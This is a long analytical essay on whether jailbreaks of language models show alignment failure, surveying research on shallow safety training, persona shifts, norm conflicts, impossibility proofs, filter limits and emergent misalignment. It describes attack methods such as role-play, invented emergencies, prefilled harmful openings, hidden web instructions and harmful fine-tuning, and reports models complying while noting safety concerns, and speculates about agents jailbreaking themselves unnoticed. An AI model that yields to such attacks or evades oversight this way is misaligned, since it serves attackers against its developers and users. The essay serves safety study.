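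### Whether flaws run out

Another approach is to check whether people find flaws less often over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla tried this with a public database of software flaws. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris, FreeBSD or Red Hat Linux. He couldn't rule out that people would keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, in which case the projected number of flaws is "effectively infinite". If so, fixing them one at a time does little to make a program safer.

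Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. Rescorla's database was unreliable about when flaws first appeared, so they traced each flaw back through the source code. Reports of flaws that had been in the system from the start of the 7.5-year study period fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of these flaws, or 87 of about 129, which would leave about 42. Ozment had used a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) and predicted a faster decline.

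They admitted they had no record of how many people were looking for flaws, for how long or with what skill. A fall in reports could mean that few flaws remained or that people had lost interest. Later data seemed to support them, at least for a while. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, up to 2020. They concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both, although new code wasn't necessarily safer than old code.

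New tools have since found many more flaws. According to Heise's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*, Mozilla had been fixing about 20 Firefox flaws a month, but in April 2026 it fixed 423, mostly thanks to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the model also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, which had gone unnoticed for nearly the whole period that Shi and colleagues studied. The earlier decline in reports partly reflected the limits of the people searching and their tools, so an estimate of undiscovered flaws covers only those that current methods can find.

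Mozilla nevertheless took the optimistic side of the old dispute and wrote that "the defects are finite". It argued that people designed Firefox in modules so they could reason about whether each part was correct. The AI also hadn't found any bug that an excellent human researcher couldn't have found. One extraordinary month can't confirm that the defects are finite, but a steep fall in new discoveries over the following years would be strong evidence if equally good tools were still searching.

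### Whether this transfers to AI models

Mozilla's argument doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody designed its weights in modules that a person can check. Ozment and Schechter's method doesn't transfer easily either. It worked because at least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD they studied was unchanged from the first, so most of the old flaws remained while people looked for them. Retraining can change every weight in a model, which may remove undiscovered jailbreaks and create new ones. The UK institute's repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 can't show whether jailbreaks were running out, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds.

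The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10^500 different prompts of 100 fragments each, and real prompts can be far longer. Even if only one in 10^400 of these were a jailbreak, there would be 10^100 of them, and no developer could remove them one at a time. Estimates would have to count techniques instead, and the total would depend on how someone grouped them.

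Retraining can also help the defender in a way that patching ordinary software usually can't. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If they are right, the number of failing inputs could fall quickly even if it is enormous.

Measuring the effort needed to find the next jailbreak may be more useful. Ozment and Schechter suggested a similar measure for software, the price of a new flaw on an open market, which would reflect the work needed to find it. For an AI model, testers could freeze one version and keep searching it with the same effort and tools. If each new universal jailbreak took longer to find than the last, that would be evidence that the jailbreaks those tools could find were running out. If the intervals stayed the same, Rescorla's pessimism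 would fit that model better.

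## Whether a jailbreak is a failure of alignment

Even a complete list of a model's jailbreaks wouldn't establish premise 3 of the argument, that the developers failed to align the model, because alignment concerns what the model was pursuing and a jailbreak only shows what it wrote under attack. Some people think we can't infer misalignment from a jailbreak because the model was still obeying a human, though not its developer. Others think nobody should have expected training to stop attackers, or that a model with good values can still be tricked.

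### Jailbreaks as a form of control

In 2023, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control. They said jailbreaks are not evidence against this, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Suppose a developer trains a model not to insult people. A user who wants insults finds a prompt that produces them, and the developer trains the model again. At each stage, the model does what the last person to act on it wanted. Pope has also compared this to a ping-pong match, where the ball changes direction because the players hit it and not because of any tendency of its own.

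This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AIs already have stubborn aims of their own. A model that stops behaving as it was trained to after a few sentences from a user doesn't seem to have aims of its own, or at least not strong ones.

The AI researcher Sam Marks pointed out that this is a poor answer to premise 3. The developer wanted a model that would never write anything racist, and a little pressure was enough to make it write something racist. Marks agreed that the attacker had succeeded at alignment, but said the developer had failed at it. Marks suggested that this happens partly because models keep tendencies from pre-training, such as continuing a text the way a web page might. Removing those tendencies is part of alignment.

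Marks is right if alignment means matching the developer's intentions. Belrose and Pope's argument works only if it doesn't matter who controls the model. A model that can be jailbroken is easy to control, but its developer can't stop other people from controlling it.

A defender of Belrose and Pope replied that a human still has to carry out the jailbreak, so the AI hasn't escaped human control. That is true of a chatbot answering one user. But an AI agent with a long-term goal might have a reason to jailbreak itself, if its training ruled out the most effective way to reach that goal. Developers would correct this when they noticed it, which could favour agents that jailbroke themselves unnoticed. This is speculation about future agents, so it limits how far Belrose and Pope's argument extends but doesn't refute what they said about chatbots.

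### Accidental and intentional harm

Even if a model can be jailbroken, its developers may have succeeded at the only task their technique was suited to. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that human feedback protects ordinary users from output they never wanted, and that it's a mistake to expect it to stop determined adversaries. They published the essay when many people were alarmed at how easily attackers got round safety training.

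As evidence of the protection, Narayanan and colleagues compare ChatGPT with earlier models. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but an opening as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to make it produce offensive stereotypes. Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days of release because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks after Galactica, and its users had to work to get such output. They think human feedback had largely solved the problem of toxic answers to unsuspecting users, and that this made a consumer industry possible.

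Serious adversaries have other options, since a government can train its own model and a scammer with a small budget can pay somebody to strip the safety training from an open one. The essay therefore recommends defending what these adversaries attack, such as social media and software. Casual troublemakers, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate, use finished products instead, so the company can watch their accounts and block known attacks. Safety training is then one useful defence among several, even if it often fails.

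A companion essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, describes misuse that requires no jailbreak. The text of a phishing email is usually harmless, because the malicious part is the web page or attachment that the victim opens. The model isn't given that part, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Perfect alignment would therefore not prevent misuse. The essay treats jailbreaks as a separate problem that may be fixable.

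These essays make a good case that safety training is the wrong way to protect against criminals, but they don't show that premise 3 is false. Companies have since tried to make their best models resist determined attackers, at least on biology and cyberattacks, and a company can fail at a task even if it was unwise to attempt it. Narayanan and colleagues are also close to the pessimists on catastrophic risks, where they advise against relying on model alignment until somebody makes a fundamental breakthrough.

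They dismiss the worry about rogue AIs in a footnote. They argue that a rogue AI would be no more capable than malicious people with AI, and that society will have to prepare for those people much sooner. Since alignment won't protect anyone from those people, they conclude that it hardly matters whether it would protect anyone from a rogue AI. I think this overlooks the possibility that a misaligned AI could be part of society's defences against criminals, which will probably depend on AIs to check software and screen messages.

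The essay is more cautious about systems with more autonomy. Narayanan and colleagues compare ordinary chatbots to content moderation on social media, where one failure seldom does much damage and moderators can clean up afterwards. They think software security is the better comparison when an assistant can read private email, because one malicious message might be enough to steal a user's data. Models do far more work of this kind now than they did in 2023, so the security comparison applies to more of their uses.

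### The case for inner misalignment

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* defends premise 3 most directly. Inner misalignment is when training rewards the right behaviour but the model learns a different aim, which produces that behaviour only until conditions change. The post argues against alignment by default, the view that capable learners converge on the human values in their training text and that alignment gets easier as models grow. It attributes this view to Belrose and Pope and to Jan Leike.

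The author considers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for nerve gas or help with attacking a random old woman. The argument has five steps:

1. The rule that the model should learn is simple: don't help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm.
2. The rule is common in the training text, where gratuitous cruelty is only a tiny fraction.
3. Developers reinforced it heavily. No rater marked a recipe for nerve gas as a good answer, and companies had strong commercial and legal reasons to get this right.
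4. The model knows that complying is wrong, apparently even while it complies.
5. After years of patches, it still complies in response to cheap tricks that wouldn't fool anybody who understood the rule.

The author concludes that the model has learned narrower habits that match the rule on familiar requests but not on unfamiliar ones. If alignment by default worked anywhere, it should have worked here. The author also concedes that solving jailbreaks now would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

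The rule is simple to state but hard to apply, because attackers seldom send the flagrant request on its own. They add circumstances that make the harm look doubtful or justified, and the model then has to judge who the user is and what they will do, usually without being able to check. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, experts couldn't agree whether the output was harmful at all. Restricting the argument to flagrant requests helps only if the request is still flagrant after the attacker has disguised it.

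The second step shows less than the optimists or the author need it to. A model trained to predict human writing has to learn what people consider wrong, but it also has to learn to predict what villains and liars say and what weapons manuals contain. A model can recite a rule because it has read about it thousands of times, but whether it follows the rule in its own answers depends on later training.

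In that later training, raters also rewarded models for doing what users asked, including writing fiction and answering hard technical questions. They presumably never approved a recipe for nerve gas, but they approved many answers to requests that resemble the disguised requests attackers use. So the developers gave the model two rules without settling which one takes priority in every unusual case.

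The claim that the model knows better has some support. Some reasoning models have noted a safety concern in the intermediate steps they write out before answering, and then complied. According to a footnote in the post, a model that knows the rule and breaks it anyway doesn't fit the view that jailbreaks are merely a lack of robustness.

Still, "inner misalignment" usually implies that the model has some other objective, and a jailbreak isn't evidence of one, because inconsistent habits explain the same behaviour. Premise 3 holds either way, since the developers wanted a model that followed the rule in all conditions and didn't get one. But people who fear an AI takeover are worried about a system with plans of its own, and a model with inconsistent habits need not have any.

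One commenter thought it more accurate to call jailbreaks evidence that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how perfect it has to be. Many optimists would accept that alignment is imperfect. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", lists earlier models that cheated on programming tests, deceived evaluators or lied a lot, but is optimistic because of progress made since those problems appeared. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, though robustness against adversaries remains unsolved and the gains aren't keeping up with the stakes. The February post is a much stronger objection to the view that models will be aligned by default than to the view that ordinary work will align them.

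### When the attacker lies

Another commenter objected that someone who falls for a trick need not have bad values. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him it is only a simulation. An AI tricked into doing something terrible would also be dangerous, but it might still have good values.

A critic of this comparison replied that Ender didn't know he was doing anything wrong, whereas a jailbroken model does. The better comparison would be a person who knows full well that murder is very bad but commits it because someone persuaded them to, without threats or rewards, and we would call that person unethical.

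This disagreement is partly about how often attackers give the model a false belief. A third participant said that a significant number of jailbreaks do this, by inventing circumstances in which helping would be right. In these cases the model's moral judgment is sound, and its mistake is believing the story. The participant also argued that a moral excuse can only work on something that has absorbed a moral system. On that view, the success of these jailbreaks is evidence that training has worked fairly well.

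A model could react to excuses without having any morals. It might simply have learned from human writing that people often agree to help after someone gives them a good reason.

Other jailbreaks don't fit the idea that the model is an honest victim of deception. Some look like gibberish, which can't persuade anyone of anything. Even jailbreaks that tell a story often become much less effective when somebody rewords them. A person who believed the story would believe it in other words too, so these jailbreaks must depend partly on their exact wording. The participants thought collections of real jailbreaks could show how common each kind is, but none of them had counted.

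Present models are very gullible, which is a weakness in its own right. Some have believed sob stories that few adults would believe. A much more intelligent system would presumably see through these stories, although con artists also fool intelligent people. If a jailbreak worked only because the model was naive, it is evidence that the model lacked an ability, and it is a poor basis for predicting what advanced systems will do.

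The amount of pressure needed to break a model matters too. Someone who would hit another person only if drugged isn't violent, but someone who attacks people over mild insults is, even if he is calm when left alone. Similarly, every lock and password system has an input that opens it, and its owner is content if that input is hard enough to find. By this standard, a model that yields to a public trick within minutes has not absorbed its rule very deeply. One that yields only after days of expert work may have absorbed it about as well as many people have, although attackers can then reuse the successful prompt on every copy of the model.

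### Which character is answering

A more radical objection in the discussion was that a language model isn't the kind of thing that can be aligned or misaligned. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text in many voices, and later training makes one character the default, usually a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The commenter who raised it argued that alignment belongs to agents, which have preferences, and that each character, or persona, is closer to an agent than the model is. Asking whether the model is aligned would then be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, when the "Do Anything Now" prompt worked on ChatGPT, it brought out a different character rather than changing the assistant's values.

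Some evidence suggests that personas are more than a metaphor. OpenAI found patterns of activity in GPT-4o that it calls "misaligned persona" features. They were more active in versions of the model that had become broadly misaligned after further training. Strengthening the most influential pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening the pattern reduced it. However, these versions had been through harmful training, so the experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks work the same way. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that persona theory doesn't fully explain even how present AIs behave.

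Andreoletti, who defended the February post in the discussion, accepted that personas are closer to agents but replied that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. On this framing, alignment by default predicts that it should be easy to train an aligned persona, and easy to make that persona so dominant that in practice no other appears, even under realistic attack. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction. They are also weak evidence against the first, because some jailbreaks work on the assistant itself.

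A formula makes the disagreement more exact. Let *q* be the probability that an input moves the model out of the assistant persona. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant gives a harmful answer, and *b* the probability that another persona does. The probability of a harmful answer is

(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

In an invented example, *a* is 0.001 and *b* is 0.5. In ordinary use, with *q* at one in 10,000, the model gives a harmful answer about 0.1% of the time. If an attacker raises *q* to 0.4, the rate rises to about 20%, although the assistant is exactly as well behaved as before. A con that fools the assistant raises *a* instead.

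The defender of personas is right that a high failure rate under attack may not be evidence about *a*. But the developer meant the assistant to answer every time, so a high *q* is also the developer's failure. The commenter conceded this to Andreoletti. The default persona's dominance fails under attack, and sometimes in long emotional conversations with vulnerable people. The commenter was encouraged by research from Christina Lu and colleagues on keeping that persona stable.

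In its memo, MIRI concludes from the same behaviour that the assistant is a reassuring persona that developers train AIs to fake, with something poorly understood and often disturbing behind it. On the persona view, the assistant is just one of the characters the model can play, and nothing in particular is behind it. Both accounts predict that a different character will sometimes appear when safety training fails, so a jailbreak can't show which is correct.

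### Values that conflict

The philosopher Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, explains jailbreaks as the result of conflicts between norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms sometimes conflict, and many attackers construct a situation in which refusing would seem unhelpful. In Millière's view, the model then follows whichever tendency the wording activates most strongly, because training has given it separate tendencies and no way of deciding between them. This explanation doesn't assume that the model has bad values, or that it has good values and was tricked. Millière defines alignment by behaviour to avoid deciding whether a language model has values at all.

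People face such conflicts constantly. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed, from what someone ought to do all things considered. Someone who has promised to meet a friend but comes across a serious accident has a duty to keep the promise and a stronger duty to help. Psychologists find that people often react by intuition first, but can notice the conflict and overrule that reaction if they have time and a reason to think.

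Con artists exploit the same weakness in people. Suppose a caller tells an employee that he is a colleague who will miss a deadline without some confidential files. The employee has a duty to help colleagues and a duty to protect information, and under stress may choose the wrong one. With time to think, the employee can ask what would happen if the caller were lying, or whether they could help more safely. Security training makes those questions habitual. Millière argues that a model's safety training produces only the immediate reaction, so developers have to correct it one kind of request at a time.

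One objection is that the model simply fails to detect how absurd the attacker's story is. Millière replies that plausible stories work as well, and that the conflict would remain even if they were true. A student who really needed practice for a debate would still be asking for hateful arguments. Models can also identify an implausible story when asked directly, so they don't lack the knowledge.

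Reasoning models don't necessarily supply the missing deliberation. Millière tested one of them, DeepSeek's R1, partly because users can read its reasoning. In several cases, R1 mentioned a safety concern and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another, it refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning already contained the content it refused to give. Millière would count a model's reasoning as genuine deliberation only if the model could detect a conflict, weigh the norms in context, resolve the conflict on principle and then act on the result. R1 often failed at the last step.

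Millière is more hopeful about OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. This training made o1 better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. But o1 still failed against 28% of attacks in a benchmark that used the most effective known techniques. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often on o1 than on the older GPT-4o.

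These models are now old, and the newer results are mixed evidence for Millière's view. If training only patched familiar requests, a model should do badly against attacks unlike those in its training. GPT-6 Astra did well on tests that included such attacks, so some of its training carried over to them. But testers kept finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, as Millière would expect.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to models, because people remember earlier attempts to fool them. A fraudster who calls the same employee fifty times with fifty versions of a story will make the employee suspicious. A chatbot user can start a new conversation after every refusal, and the model usually remembers nothing. An employee who forgot every call might eventually give in too. Companies can partly make up for the model's lack of memory by monitoring accounts, but this doesn't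 improve its moral reasoning. Millière would answer that human resilience is too low a target anyway. People expect self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and an AI doesn't get tired or flustered.

Some optimists share most of this diagnosis. One argues that jailbreaks confuse a model about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness and "don't turn it evil", and expects the confusion to disappear as models become more capable. Millière doubts that general ability is enough, since R1 was among the best reasoners of its time. Both would accept a modest version of premise 3, that the developers wanted a model that balances its norms sensibly even when someone tries to stop it from doing so, and didn't produce one.

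### Hard cases

Whether a given jailbreak supports premise 3 depends mostly on whose intention the output violated and whether somebody misled the model.

| Case | Whose intention was violated | Was the model misled? | Support for premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagrant request succeeds with gibberish attached | The developer's | No | Strong |
| The model plays a character that ignores the rules | The developer's | Not about the facts, though it may treat the exchange as fiction | Strong, if the assistant was meant to stay in charge |
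| A user invents an emergency | The developer's | Yes, about the circumstances | Weak, because the model may only be gullible |
| A scammer asks for an ordinary business email | The developer's | Yes, about the purpose | None |
| A web page contains hidden instructions that an assistant follows | The developer's and the user's | Yes, about whose instructions count | Moderate |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model to obey every request | The original developer's | No | Almost none |

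Belrose and Pope are largely right about the retrained model. The person who retrained it has effectively become its developer, and the model does what that person intends. The retraining shows that the original training was easy to undo, which is important for policy on open-weight models, but the original developer never had a chance to align the resulting model.

Hidden instructions are harder to classify. A model that follows them is serving a stranger against its own user, so it is not doing what the user wanted. It may still be trying to help, having mistaken the stranger's text for a legitimate instruction. A human assistant who made this mistake once would seem careless, but one who obeyed any note left on the desk would not be working for the employer in any useful sense. So the cruder the hidden instruction a model follows, the more strongly the failure supports premise 3.

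Sometimes a model misbehaves with hardly any attacker involved. MIRI describes how xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic remarks, which clearly violated the company's intentions. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which puts part of the blame on users. Insofar as users provoked the remarks, this was a very easy jailbreak, but any remarks they didn't provoke are better evidence of misalignment than a jailbreak, because they took no effort to elicit.

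## Why safety training fails under attack

The work needed to prevent the next jailbreak depends on what caused the last one, whether or not jailbreaks count as misalignment. If a model failed because it had never seen a certain kind of request, it may only need more examples, but a flaw built into how language models work could survive any amount of training. Researchers have proposed several causes, and a single jailbreak may involve more than one.

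### Training that covers too few situations

Developers can only train a model on the requests they think to include, and *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* attributes jailbreaks to gaps in that training. The model's refusals may depend partly on features that the harmful requests in training happened to share, such as wording or layout.

One experiment suggests that models learn to link bad behaviour to the format of their training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code, and some also began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. They did this more often when they had to answer in a format resembling code, and even models that had seemed unaffected gave malicious answers in that format. If bad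 behaviour can depend on format, refusals probably can too.

The remedy is to train on a wider range of examples, and how much work this takes depends on how broadly each example protects the model. If training on one unusual format protects only against that format, developers have to think of every format and combination, while an attacker needs just one they missed. If a few examples protect against a whole class of attacks, the problem is ordinary engineering. Developers can find out which is true by training on some kinds of attack and testing on others, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that at least some of the protection generalises.

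### Helpfulness against refusal

The same training teaches a model both to refuse some requests and to be helpful, and Millière explains jailbreaks as conflicts between these two tendencies. Helpfulness training can cause harm even without an attacker. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, using data with refusals removed. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, partly because it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user.

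A model may also comply with a request that it recognises as harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research showing that models can represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An attack could therefore change the decision while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Letting models reason before they answer has not reliably protected them from attacks. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the decision to refuse or comply is largely settled when the reasoning begins, so later steps often have little influence on it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that in some poorly defended models, internal signs of refusal instead lasted through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), altering the inputs lowered a model's safety score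 by 6.67 percentage points without reasoning and by 12.51 points with the longest reasoning.

Better training can fix some of this. Models with stronger safety records, such as Qwen3-thinking, showed little or no late collapse, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment improved how o1 handled both harmful and harmless requests. Developers had therefore not yet reached the point where every gain in safety makes a model less helpful. But when the harm depends on facts the model can't check, such as who the user is, the developer has to choose which mistakes to accept, and a jailbreak that exploits this choice is poor evidence that alignment is hard.

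### Safety a few words deep

Safety training may also change too little of the model's behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which are now old, and found that safety training had mainly changed how the models begin their answers. (Tokens are the words and word fragments a model writes one at a time.) The Llama chat model opened its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

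The researchers then took base models, which had no safety training, and began their answers with the first few words of a refusal. Depending on the words used, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models learn how refusals usually continue from the many human refusals in their training text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers.

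That protection is weak once a harmful answer has started. When safety-trained models were given longer openings of a harmful answer to continue, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training produces this weakness because it contains almost no examples of recovery. People who write example answers for training don't naturally start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model for its own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad beginning that it could learn to recover from.

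Researchers made a model more resistant to several common attacks by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, with much of the gain well past the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer continues, so developers may be able to use this existing signal. These results suggest that shallow training is a correctable fault in the method.

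Safety can also be shallow in the sense that it depends on a small share of a model's neurons. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites a study in which as few as 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on its safety, and another in which changing a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to exploit this, so it matters most for open-weight models.

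### Whether a bad input must always exist

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training can remove every jailbreak. The best-known attempt is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

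*P* = *α* × *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) × *P*₊

Here *α* is the weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight *α* is above zero, however small.
- The bad part's average score is at most some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. When the bad part writes a text, each new sentence is more probable under the bad part than under the good part, by an average factor whose logarithm is more than *β*.

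Under these assumptions, for any small number *ε*, some prompt brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. The number of sentences needed is at most

(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) / *β*.

This works much like Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds that the text comes from the bad part start at *α*/(1 − *α*), and each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies them by roughly *e*^*β*, so even tiny odds become large after a few such sentences.

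Experiments with Llama models suggested values between 18 and 30 for log(1/*α*), and between 5 and 20 for *β*. When log(1/*α*) is 30, the bad part has a weight of about one in ten trillion. With *β* at 10 and *ε* at 0.1, an attack still needs only about 3.4 sentences. Making the bad part another thousand times rarer adds 0.7 of a sentence. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows only the best, that adds less than half a sentence.

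If the assumptions hold, training that only makes bad behaviour rarer can't remove every jailbreak. The developer would have to eliminate the bad part of the model completely or, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, control the model in some other way while it runs.

The theorem proves less than people often suppose. It guarantees only that the average score of the model's next sentence can be pushed close to *γ*. If the bad part of the model is only slightly rude, the theorem guarantees only slight rudeness. It doesn't guarantee accurate instructions for a weapon, and it doesn't cover a product that adds filters or bans accounts. Its assumptions are also hard to check. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins.

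In a forum discussion of the February 2026 post, one reader overstated this result, calling it "solid mathematical proof" that nobody can fix jailbreaking and saying that a suitable prompt could raise the probability of any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to 1. The reader retracted the claim about probability after rereading the paper. Under the theorem, a prompt can bring the model's behaviour close to that of its bad part, but that part need not produce any particular output reliably. Another participant undersold the theorem as showing only that a model can repeat something it has already said, when it covers whole kinds of behaviour rather than particular sentences.

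Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that a model gives meaningful answers, some of them harmful, and that an attacker can shift the probabilities of those answers by a fixed amount. They prove that a jailbreak is likely to exist unless training has already made the model extremely safe. They call jailbreaks unavoidable, but they assume much of the attacker's power, and their result makes an exception for the extremely safe models that developers are trying to build.

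### The cost of finding it

The participant who dismissed Wolf's theorem made a better point about the time an attack takes, using a comparison with passwords, which are secure only because guessing them takes too long. A random password of 12 characters, chosen from the 94 on a standard keyboard, has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. Trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take 15 million years, even though the password is short. Likewise, a limit on the length of a successful prompt doesn't determine how long it would take to find one.

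Language models are less secure than good passwords in some ways. An attacker can use a model's partial or hesitant answer to improve the next attempt, while a wrong password guess normally gives no hint about the right one. Many different inputs can also make a model fail. Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and prove, with an extra assumption, that most sufficiently long texts written by the bad part would make the whole model misbehave. When they used texts from a stand-in for the bad part, a Llama 2 chat model began misbehaving within a few sentences. However, they tested traits such as disagreeableness, so their results are weak evidence about heavily guarded subjects such as biological weapons.

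A developer could in principle make the shortest successful jailbreak too long for anyone to find or for a model to read. The reader who retracted the claim agreed that this would solve the problem, but thought the amount of text models can read was growing much faster than the length of the shortest jailbreak. A model that takes 10 minutes to break and one that takes a thousand years both have an input that makes them fail, so proofs that such inputs exist can't replace measurements of the effort needed to find them.

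### What filters cannot do

Filters add a defence that Wolf's theorem leaves out, but they have theoretical limits too. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter doesn't have enough computing time to discover what the model can. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computing.

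They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even if the filters run for longer than the model. The result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

Both theorems show only that some model defeats the filters, and the researchers constructed the models in their proofs to do this. They consider this enough because a regulator might require a filter that works on any company's model. But a company only has to protect its own model. It can also use filters that inspect the model's internal activity or use more computing to check inputs, and the theorems don't rule these out. The result therefore implies that good filtering may require a lot of computing, and that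 filters that use little computing can't guarantee safety on their own.

In a separate experiment, two small public filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Those filters were weak, but a better one might have caught the prompts they missed.

### Whether good behaviour is as easy to restore

People who control a model's weights can also train it further. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. A pessimist can take this as a sign that the good behaviour was superficial. An optimist can reply that if so little training removes good behaviour, a little might also restore it.

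The best evidence for the optimist comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. On selected ordinary questions, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 20%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 reached about 50%. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, for example for teaching. This suggests the models learned from the intent the code implied.

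Repairing the damage took far fewer examples. Wang and colleagues almost completely removed a misaligned GPT-4o's misaligned answers by training it on secure code, using 120 examples by one of their counts and 200 by another. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) reports that 800 examples brought the rate close to zero, even though they came from the unsafe data that had caused the problem. The misaligned model learned to imitate the probabilities an aligned model would assign to the words.

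Developers may also be able to prevent the damage. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of internal patterns during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

Some repairs are incomplete. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one they repaired with secure code, so training on another subject may mainly suppress the wider symptoms. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting a Llama model's internal activity, instead of retraining it, lowered its misalignment rate only from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), retraining a particular ability reduced misalignment only if the bad training had damaged that ability.

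In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether the repairs are as quick as they look. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared. They tested only one model, so this doesn't refute the results with GPT-4o, but other studies of repair need the same check.

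It is also unclear how much these experiments reveal about jailbreaks. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept harmful requests did not become generally malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusal and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures, and says researchers still disagree about why the bad behaviour spreads. A quick fix for one failure may not work for the other. The difference also makes a model's willingness to answer a forbidden question weaker evidence that it has generally malicious tendencies.

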